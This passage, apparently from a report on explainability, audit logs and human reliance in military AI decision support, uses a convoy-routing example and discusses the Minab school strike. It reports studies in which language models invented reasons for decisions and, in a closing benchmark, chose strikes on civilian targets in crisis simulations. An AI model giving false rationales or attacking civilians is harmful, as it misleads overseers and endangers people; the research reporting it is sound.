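Other studies have found the same tendency. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every model reported at least 90 per cent of the applicants' details correctly on each dataset. Models were more likely to misstate whether a detail had helped or hurt the applicant when it sounded bad but had helped. In German credit data, three such details, including having no checking account, accounted for 43 per cent of these errors. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a rejection, the models invented a reason.

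Software can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts the rank, sign and value of each input from the finished text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This check would catch a positive score described as negative, but it would probably miss "extended unemployment", because the text gave the score and its sign correctly and only the reason was wrong.

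The mortgage system in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) writes its reasoning, then an explanation, and finally its decision. Training rewards correct decisions and, in texts for consumers, readable and polite writing. After training, the system's decisions were more accurate, and loan professionals preferred its explanations to those of the untrained model. However, none of these rewards directly penalises a false reason for a correct decision.

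For the convoy, the SHAP scores were 0.20 for the drone image, 0.20 for the driver's report and 0.10 for the forecast. A language model might turn them into "Two independent reports of a landslide, together with heavy rain, make the southern road impassable." The scores don't show that the reports are independent, that the rain is heavy or that trucks cannot get through, but all three claims would make the officer more confident.

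### Checking a convoy rationale

An officer can still get useful information from a written rationale by treating each sentence as a separate claim. Suppose the model gives the following reasons for taking the northern route.

| Sentence in the rationale | Can the three reports confirm it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| "A drone image shows a landslide on the southern road." | Yes, if the report matches the image | Looking at the image |
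| "A driver has independently confirmed it." | Only that the driver reported a landslide | Asking whether the driver saw it or heard about it on the radio |
| "Rain will slow trucks on the unpaved southern road." | Only that the forecast predicts rain | A map or a recent road survey |
| "The northern bridge is open." | No, none of them mentions it | The engineers' records |
| "The northern route is therefore safer." | No, this is a judgment | The officer's own assessment of both routes |
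| "The landslide was the main reason for my recommendation." | No, this is about the model | Running the model without either landslide report, and then without the forecast |
| "Without the landslide, I would have recommended the south." | No, this is also about the model | Running the model without either landslide report |

Engineers have reopened the bridge, so the model's sentence about it is true, but the model had no report to base that sentence on. The model might have written the same thing last week, when the bridge was damaged.

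The last two sentences sound equally authoritative, but the earlier measurements support only the first. The landslide reports did affect the model more than the forecast did. Without those reports, however, the model still recommends north half the time, so its claim about what it would have done is no better than chance.

Software can help check the sentences that the reports might confirm. *FaithLens* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model judge whether a document supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Such checkers catch obvious errors better than subtle ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations on citations. Of the cases they should have flagged, they caught 93 to 100 per cent of the easy ones but only 52 to 83 per cent of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms, at 5 per cent, but found only 54 per cent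 of the hard cases. "Independently confirmed" is probably a hard case, because the driver's report describes the landslide and differs from the claim by a single word.

Checking the rationale's sentences also can't reveal what it leaves out, such as a driver's warning about a weak culvert on the northern road. Somebody has to search the reports for facts that count against the recommendation and check whether the rationale mentions them. With three reports, the officer can do this in a couple of minutes, and reading the reports before the rationale may be quicker.

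## Audit layers: recording and replaying the whole pipeline

An officer can check the model's rationale against three reports on the morning the convoy leaves. An investigator can do the same four months later only if somebody kept the reports, the prompt and the name of the model. The audit layer, the recording software around the model, keeps these records. It can also run checks, such as whether a report is too old to rely on, and it doesn't need access to the model's internal numbers.

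Most of the rules on military AI require logs but don't specify their contents. A policy memo by Solomon, in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, proposes specific requirements. In strategic planning and crises, an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve a language model's output before anyone used it. A decision log would hold the prompt, the output and a brief justification. Every output would also carry a timestamp and the name of a supervising human, and a new oversight committee would store it for at least five years. These records would establish who approved what, but an investigator would need more to work out what went wrong.

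### What to keep from each step

The record starts with the user's account, the time and the exact wording of the query. The wording matters because some models favour whichever route the query names first.

For the search step, the log needs to record which databases the software searched, which documents it found and how it ranked them, including some that fell below the cutoff. In the first convoy request, the engineer's note never reached the model, so a log of the prompt alone would omit it.

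Each document also needs a record of its provenance, meaning its origin, date and handling. One date is not enough, because a clerk may upload a photograph two years after it was taken. The log should show when somebody observed the road, when the observation entered the database and when anyone last checked it against the road itself. It should also show whether one report derives from another.

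The log should keep the full prompt as the model received it, with marks showing where each report begins and ends. A link to the template and the reports is not enough, since someone may edit either later. The log should also record the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, and every request to outside tools with its result.

The last entries cover what the officer saw and did. The model may have written three paragraphs when the officer saw only a line on a map, so the log has to keep both. It should also record what the officer opened, changed and approved. The record for the second convoy request might look like this.

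| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Planning officer, account P-117, 14 October, 06:42 |
| Query | "Should the convoy take the southern or the northern route?" |
| Search | Route-report database, last updated 06:38; 46 matches, top three kept |
| Documents retrieved | 1. Drone image, taken 06:10, labelled "southern road: landslide" by vision program 4.2 |
| | 2. Driver's report of the landslide, 06:25, based on the drone crew's radio call |
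| | 3. Forecast of rain, issued 04:00 |
| Documents passed over | 4. Engineers' note that the northern bridge has reopened, three days old |
| | 5. Driver's warning about a weak culvert on the northern road, 12 days old |
| Prompt | Full text, 1,912 tokens, template version 9 |
| Model | Exact version, temperature 0.7, random seed 4401 |
| Tool calls | Map service: 61 km by the northern route, 48 km by the southern |
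| Output | "A landslide has blocked the southern road, so take the northern route." |
| Display | Northern route highlighted, sentence shown, report dates hidden |
| Officer's actions | Opened the drone image for 20 seconds; opened no other report; approved the northern route at 06:51 |
| Links | Hash of the previous record, hash of this one |

An investigator could learn three things here that no chart of scores shows. The driver was repeating what the drone crew had said, so the two landslide reports come from one observation. The culvert warning was in the database but never reached the model. The officer would have had to open the reports to see how old they were.

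### Linked hashes

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it after an accident. Linked hashes make edits visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, its hash. With a good function, changing a single character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash together:

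$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means the software joins the two texts before hashing them.

A toy hash function, for example, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry as a number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose someone later changes the time of the drone image from 06:10 to 06:40 to make it seem more recent.

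| Entry | Original | Hash | After the edit | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the drone image | 610 | 610 | 640 | 640 |
| Recommendation (north = 1) | 1 | 271 | 1 | 481 |
| Time of approval | 651 | 548 | 651 | 018 |

The edit changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept the final hash, 548, can tell that the log has changed. An edit that leaves the final hash the same would be easy to find with this toy function, but not with a real one such as SHA-256.

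Someone who controls the whole log can still edit a record and recalculate all the later hashes, so the unit should regularly send its latest hash to an organisation it does not control, such as an inspector general's office. If the unit sends a hash every hour, that person has at most an hour to rewrite or delete a new record unnoticed.

The chain protects records only after they enter it. If the vision program mislabels a shadow as a landslide, the log will keep the wrong label unaltered.

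### Why a replay can give a different answer

The simplest form of replay shows an investigator the stored prompt, output and screen in order. This always works because nothing has to run again. Rerunning the model on the stored prompt is more useful because it allows experiments, but the new answer may differ from the original.

Random sampling is the most obvious reason a rerun may produce a different output. If the log holds the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, a rerun can repeat those choices. Some commercial providers don't let customers set or see the seed.

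Even with the same seed, different hardware can produce slightly different probabilities. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many small processors, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

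The worst case is a model that can no longer be run. After a change of model like Maven's, an investigator would need an archived copy of the old model or continued access to it.

A tester should therefore begin by rerunning the unaltered prompt many times. Suppose the audit layer recorded in October that the model recommended north in 90 of 100 test runs. If the archived copy does so in 87, the gap could easily be chance. If it does so in only 60, something important has changed, and experiments on that copy would be weak evidence about the original recommendation.

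### Taking a report out months later

Once the rerun matches, software can use the stored prompt to test what the model would have recommended without a particular report. The log marks where each report begins and ends, so the software can delete the drone image, the driver's report or both and run the model again. With three reports, it can run all eight combinations and calculate the SHAP or LIME scores from the results, as a tester could have done on the day.

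The log also shows which reports belong together, which those methods cannot detect. The software therefore uses provenance to divide the prompt into inputs before it calculates any scores. Because of the entry "based on the drone crew's radio call", it scores the two landslide reports as one input, at 0.40.

The tester can also add passed-over documents to the prompt. Suppose adding the culvert warning lowers the probability of recommending north from 0.90 to 0.35. This drop of 0.55 is larger than the whole effect of the landslide reports, so the search software's decision to keep three documents instead of five would have affected the recommendation more than anything the model read.

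Agents make such tests harder because, when a report is missing, an agent may make a request it didn't make in the original run, and the log has no stored reply to it. If the agent asks for a new satellite picture, a live reply would show the road at the time of the test. The tester can supply a plausible reply or stop the run there, and should record that choice in the test report.

If the vendor displayed SHAP scores when the decision was made, the log should store them too, along with the baseline, the way the prompt was divided and the number of runs. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later chart differs because the model changed or because the scores were calculated differently.

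### Tables that choose the route

Some layers shape the answer as well as recording it. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, have language models fill in standard analytical forms, and ordinary software then calculates the result. One of these forms, Question-Option-Criteria, lists the options, gives each criterion a weight and scores every option on every criterion. The total for option *o* is

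$$S_o=\sum_c w_c\,s_{oc}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of criterion *c* and $s_{oc}$ is the option's score on it. For the convoy, with scores out of 10, the table might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road is open | 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Short travel time | 0.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Copes with rain | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **7.3** | **4.0** |

The software recommends the northern road because its overall score is 7.3 and the southern road's is 4.0. The table determines the recommendation, unlike a rationale that the model writes afterwards. An officer can also change the table by hand. If a crew clears the landslide and the officer raises the southern road's first score from 2 to 9, that road's overall score rises to 7.5 and the software recommends it instead, without running the model again.

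But the table doesn't show where the 2 came from. Jansen and Pehlke draw an "explainability barrier" between the calculation, which anyone can follow, and the language model underneath, which supplies the numbers. A model biased toward the first-named route could give it better scores. In their design, several agents play different stakeholders and score the options separately, so that software can flag unusual scores. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may share the same bias.

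Jansen and Pehlke tested the method on 102 investment proposals from a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online body whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. The members had approved 70 and rejected 32. GPT-5 agreed with them on 53, or 52 per cent. Approving every proposal would have matched 69 per cent of the members' decisions, and only two of the seven models, both small open ones, did better.

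Jansen and Pehlke put more weight on a penalty score that gives 10 points for approving a proposal the members rejected and 1 point for rejecting one they approved. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty, 76, but a program that rejected every proposal would have scored 70. Agreement with a vote doesn't show that the vote was wise, or that the scores in the table reflect how the model weighed the proposal.

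In another test, closer to military logistics, they ran a related method 100 times on the movement of clothing from China to the Nordic countries. On average it found 55.5 per cent of the 26 factors identified in an earlier human study, but single runs ranged from 23 to 81 per cent with the same instructions. A convoy system that generates its own criteria might similarly include bridge strength on one run and omit it on the next. Fixing the criteria and weights in advance would prevent this, but the system would then miss whatever the designers did not foresee.

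The paper acknowledges that retrieval can bring outdated or biased information into the table and proposes timestamp controls as future work. In the convoy table, a score of 9 for an open road looks the same whether the report behind it is an hour or a year old.

### From sentences to map symbols

An officer under time pressure may prefer a map to a table. *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts* (Nias, Baddol and colleagues) describes a system that converts a language model's text into standard military symbols. A parser picks out objects, their status and location, and conditional wording such as "if the rain continues". A second module puts these details into a simple structure, and fixed rules match them to symbols from MIL-STD-2525, the US military's standard set. The screen displays the symbols beside the model's full text.

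The system withholds a symbol if the text does not support a reliable match. If the model writes "the southern road may be difficult", the rules might produce no symbol, because "difficult" could mean mud, a landslide or enemy fire. Nias and colleagues treat the missing symbol as useful information, since the officer can infer from it that the text is ambiguous. But a road without a symbol could also look like a clear road on a map, so the screen would need to show that the system withheld a symbol, and the log should record why.

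The symbols represent what the model wrote. If it wrongly writes that the bridge is out, the rules will produce the symbol for a closed bridge, and that familiar symbol may look more official than the sentence did. The log therefore needs to link each symbol to the sentence it was drawn from, and that sentence to a report.

Nias and colleagues present the system as a design and do not claim that it improves decisions. They have not tested it with military users or validated it in live or simulated operations. The rules are easy to inspect, but it is still unknown how often the parser analyzes a sentence incorrectly.

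### What a log could settle about Minab

The school in Minab that was struck on the first day of the Iran war had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images it reviewed also showed that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The same block still contained buildings that the Guard's navy used, which Just Security describes as lawful targets.

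The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the school as military when the agency passed the data to Central Command, according to people who told The New York Times about the investigation's preliminary findings. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a US senator, cited reports that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019, yet the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The analyst had flagged the change in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

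CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, but they agree that the information was old.

The role of AI is much less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people had made the mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cited reports that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered tools. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several causes. EconoTimes'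 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, but describes AI's role as unresolved while the inquiry remains unpublished.

These reports do not necessarily contradict each other. Maven could have passed on an old database entry without any language model assessing it, and people could have approved it too quickly. "Overreliance on AI" could refer to that, or to reliance on a language model that ranked the school as a target. A complete log would show which happened by recording which software put the site on the list and the input it received.

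A log could also show when somebody last observed the building, whether a warning about old data appeared, who dismissed it and what reason they gave. According to Semafor, reviewers who notice an anomaly can also ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in the Minab case, but a log could show whether they did.

A feature-attribution chart would have helped little, because it shows which input mattered but not whether that input was current. A provenance entry could show that, but it would have to list the date of the last observation separately from the date of validation. A record marked "revalidated January 2026" looks current even if the last person to study the building did so before the fence went up.

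The 2019 note is a harder case because it was in a separate tool. A log of the targeting pipeline would not contain it, even among the passed-over documents. At best, an investigator could see from the list of databases searched that the tool was not included.

A log could not settle the legal questions either. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, as Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. A record of a dismissed warning would be strong evidence of recklessness, but lawyers would still have to argue about what the commander knew and what was feasible on the first day of a war.

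Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the verifying software reads the same outdated database, it will confirm the same mistake. The log should therefore show which new evidence the software compared with the old label.

### Storage, secrecy and lost connections

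Text takes up little space. Suppose each of Maven's roughly 80,000 users makes 20 requests a day and each request, with all its intermediate steps, produces 200 kilobytes of records. The records would total 320 gigabytes a day, or about 580 terabytes over the five years that Solomon proposes, which a large organisation can easily store. Video takes up much more space. A drone feed of 5 megabits per second fills 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 1,000 drones flying ten hours a day would produce over 8,000 terabytes a year. The log could keep only the few frames behind each recommendation, but investigators may later want the rest of the footage.

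Secrecy is harder to deal with. A full prompt may combine an intercepted phone call, an agent's report and a unit's location, so the log becomes as sensitive as its most secret document and a valuable target for an enemy. The people who need the log may also not be allowed to read it. The Asser Institute points out that classification already makes targeting mistakes difficult to investigate. One solution is to keep the documents in their own secure systems and put only their hashes, dates and origins in the shared log. But a hash can still reveal content that is easy to guess. Someone who knows that an entry says either "north" or "south" can hash both words and compare the results with the log, so the software should add a long secret random number to the content before hashing it.

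Vendors hold some of the evidence needed for an audit, and the military cannot log what they withhold. A vendor may change the model behind an unchanged product name, add standing instructions that the customer never sees, or supply only a summary of the model's written reasoning. Contracts would need to require exact version numbers and access to retired models for as long as the military keeps the logs. Storing a retired model is cheap, since a trillion parameters at one byte each fit in a terabyte. Persuading a vendor to hand over its most valuable product, or to keep suitable hardware available for years, would probably cost far more.

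A unit without a connection has to keep its own log and merge it with the main one later. The device's clock may be wrong, and the enemy may capture or destroy the device before the merge. Numbering the records at least makes a gap visible. The unit's copy of the database also becomes outdated while it is offline. If the convoy's laptop last connected two days ago, it has no report of this morning's landslide, and its recommendation to go south could be reasonable given the data it had. An investigator would need to see the time of the last update to recognise this.

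Finally, people have to review the logs. At 1.6 million requests a day, spending ten minutes on one in every thousand would occupy 33 people full time, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had three staff in February. Software could send reviewers the cases most likely to matter, such as those where an officer dismissed a warning about old data. The reviewers would also need the authority to stop something. According to published accounts of Minab, an analyst had recorded the crucial fact seven years before the strike. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report such concerns and for reviewing a target after they do.

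## Whether explanations improve the human decision

An audit log helps people review a decision after it has been carried out. An explanation should help the officer while making the decision, by making it easier to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers test this by giving some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation. In most of these experiments, explanations affect how often people follow the software more than how often they decide correctly.

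### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to someone else, and uses "reliance" for whether people act on advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, an officer may distrust software that recommends convoy routes but follow it because there is no time to do anything else. If officers report more trust after seeing a SHAP chart, that doesn't show that they follow the software more often or that the convoys take better routes.

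Agreement with the software is easier to count, but whether it is good depends on whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system will do well without exercising any judgment.

For a choice between two routes, the share of correct decisions is

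$$A = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *x* is the share of right recommendations that the officer follows, and *y* is the share of wrong ones that the officer overrides. Suppose explanations raise *x* from 90 to 95 per cent but lower *y* from 30 to 15 per cent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees with the software (80% of its advice is right) | 86% | 93% |
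| Officer chooses the better route (80% is right) | 78% | 79% |
| Officer agrees with the software (60% is right) | 82% | 91% |
| Officer chooses the better route (60% is right) | 66% | 63% |

These explanations only make the officer more likely to agree with the software. That improves decisions overall if the software is right more than 75 per cent of the time and worsens them if it is right less often. Even when decisions improve overall, the officer catches half as many of the software's mistakes as without the explanations, and that loss outweighs the benefit if the mistakes include sending trucks onto a broken bridge.

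### Adding an explanation

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and the effort of reading them could cancel out the benefit. They helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. These lessons came from many teams with different systems and tasks, so they don't provide a single estimate of the effect.

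Also in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an experiment that made many researchers more sceptical of explanations. It used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites this study as evidence that people sometimes defer blindly when they see an explanation. It also cites a 2025 review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much, so making them more willing to accept its advice is not always a mistake.

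The US Army Research Laboratory has since run a similar test with a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

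The type of explanation, or its absence, had no significant effect on accuracy and accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in it. It did affect how often people followed the prediction, accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Explanations made people more likely to follow predictions, whether right or wrong. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but Marusich and colleagues treat this as exploratory. The participants were civilians, and an officer who chooses a convoy route may never learn whether another would have been better.

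Explanations can raise accuracy simply by making people follow a model that is better than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who always followed it would have been right equally often. People who saw only its overall advice correctly followed or overrode it in 61.8 per cent of cases. The figure was 63.9 per cent with explanations and 66.9 per cent when people also saw separate advice for each type of data. The extra information changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

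The effect of an explanation also depends on its reader and format. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's.

| Explanation and reader | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 36.9% | 51.1% |
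| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 59.0% | 53.0% |

People without AI experience found the text explanations almost equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced people judged better with text explanations. With bar charts, the usual format for SHAP scores, they changed their decisions slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

Some results are more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave its sources. For the convoy, a link to the driver's report could therefore be more useful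 than another paragraph of reasoning.

Explanations take time to read, which a commander may not have. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. With explanations, people felt they understood the recommendations better but took longer to choose. Explanations in a fixed structure added less than half as much time as free text. A convoy display might therefore always show each report's source, age and preferred route in the same place.

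People may also examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. An officer who already prefers the southern route may therefore be less likely to notice that the bridge report is out of date.

### Cadets and aircraft

Militaries have made both kinds of error. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress,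 rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

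People's combined knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI affected how often they switched after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge may think they understand AI without recognising its limits.

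But the advice was sometimes right, so switching could be the correct choice. Better evidence of judgment comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, about half of the switches made by those with little AI background corrected an error, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. Only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable group are based on few people. People who know more about AI may also differ from others in ways that the analysis did not capture. The result is a reason to be wary of assuming that a one-hour introduction to AI will make officers more careful.

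Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

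Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. This comparison is doubtful because the figures may include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals nearly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

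The cadets responded more than the public to information about testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's two rates were almost equal. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Responding to such a claim about reliability would help cadets in the field only if the claim were true.

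In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested officer cadets in Australia on a harder moral decision. The cadets watched filmed scenes through a simulated gunsight and decided whether to shoot a person who might be holding a weapon. Some scenes carried correct or incorrect labels like those a computer-vision system would produce. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets who watched clear video or on another 27 who watched blurred video.

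Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. The cadets sometimes misjudged what they saw. In one clear scene with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person held a rifle but only 32 per cent when the person held an oddly shaped camera. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect of the labels, and the labels included no reasons. A planning officer, who cannot see the northern bridge, would probably depend more on the software than these cadets did.

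### Who needs the reasons

None of the experiments with cadets tested explanations, so the argument about what soldiers need still rests largely on reasoning. The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly serve the people who design AI systems and fix their faults. An engineer who knows why a system misread a target can correct the program or its training. A soldier mostly needs to predict when the system will work, and can learn this through practice without knowing why.

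Wood points out that nobody reads explanations during a mission if a weapon operates without human supervision. If a human does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that the system is misjudging, while a long one may overwhelm the reader. Wood cites Cynthia Rudin's example of two heat maps of the same photograph. They were meant to show which parts of the image supported identifying its subject as a husky and which supported identifying it as a flute, but they looked almost the same.

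Wood also worries that if a system explains itself, commanders may assume that anyone with general AI training can operate it, and cut the time soldiers spend learning that particular system. Wood would rather have people and machines train together, and compares this to working with animals in combat. Wood gives no experimental evidence that explanations cause false confidence, but the finding that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers partly supports the argument.

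Others want commanders to understand the systems they use. According to Wood, the Red Cross and the Pentagon include explainability among the conditions for responsible use. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, asks whether commanders can override, audit and understand a language model's output. *Through a Glass, Darkly* describes how the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have strained such commitments, partly because there are no clear guidelines on how much commanders need to understand. The legal argument for explainability is that commanders with a duty to take precautions have to know which facts to check, and they can't learn this from a system's good success rate.

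The first convoy request supports this view. The software recommends the southern route because its information shows the northern bridge as damaged, but engineers have since reopened it. An officer who knows only that the software is usually right will probably accept the recommendation. An officer who can see that the recommendation depends on two bridge reports, and can see their dates, can phone the engineers and find out that the bridge is open.

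Now suppose the bridge really is damaged, but the software is the faulty version that favours whichever route the query names first. It gives the same reason, the engineers confirm it, and the officer becomes more confident in software that would have recommended the south even if the bridge were intact. Wood's position is stronger here, because an officer who has used this software for months may have noticed that its advice changes with the wording of the question, and a tester could discover this by swapping the order of the routes.

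Reasons therefore help the officer check facts about the road, but they are poor evidence of whether the software works. Wood's objections also apply more to weapons in fast combat than to a planner with ten minutes to spare. A dated list of reports still helps this officer.

Language models don't reliably give officers the information they need to check an answer. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses, including answers about whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the responses averaged at least 3.4 for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on them, but only 2.43 for showing sources, assumptions or reasoning. The raters often disagreed, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that a response can seem ready to use while giving the officer little to check.

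### Testing instead of explaining

Perry argues that military leaders should base their trust in language models on "measurable, field-tested performance under pressure". Field testing has a clear advantage over explanation, because testers can compare the recommended routes with what happened on the roads without having to settle what a faithful account of the model's reasoning would look like. If the software chose well in 95 of 100 realistic trials, and officers without it did so in 80, that is a good reason to use it even if nobody can explain its recommendations.

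But an average success rate can hide conditions in which the software performs badly. Suppose testers try it on 1,000 past convoys. It is right for 98 per cent of the 900 that travelled in dry weather and 60 per cent of the 100 that travelled in rain, or 94 per cent overall. An officer who sees only the overall rate on a rainy morning will trust the software far too much. Testing and explanation work better together here than either does alone. Separate rates for dry and wet weather would solve the problem of the misleading average, and a list of the retrieved reports, including the forecast, would show the officer which rate applies.

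Detecting rare failures requires many trials. If software makes a disastrous mistake in 1 per cent of cases, 100 trials have a 37 per cent chance of revealing none. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the convoy will travel.

The system could also show an estimate of uncertainty with each recommendation. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions with this information than with a prediction alone. For the convoy, the share of runs that recommend north would not be enough, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Testers would also have to check how often the model is right when that share of its runs agree.

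Tests can also reveal behaviour that a chart for one recommendation would miss. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) presents a benchmark of how language models choose targets in a crisis. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for fictional nations in 90 multi-turn simulations set in three regions. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian and dual-use targets and scored each action for the civilian casualties it might cause.

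All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models tolerated more harm as the crisis went on, with the average casualty score for all models rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

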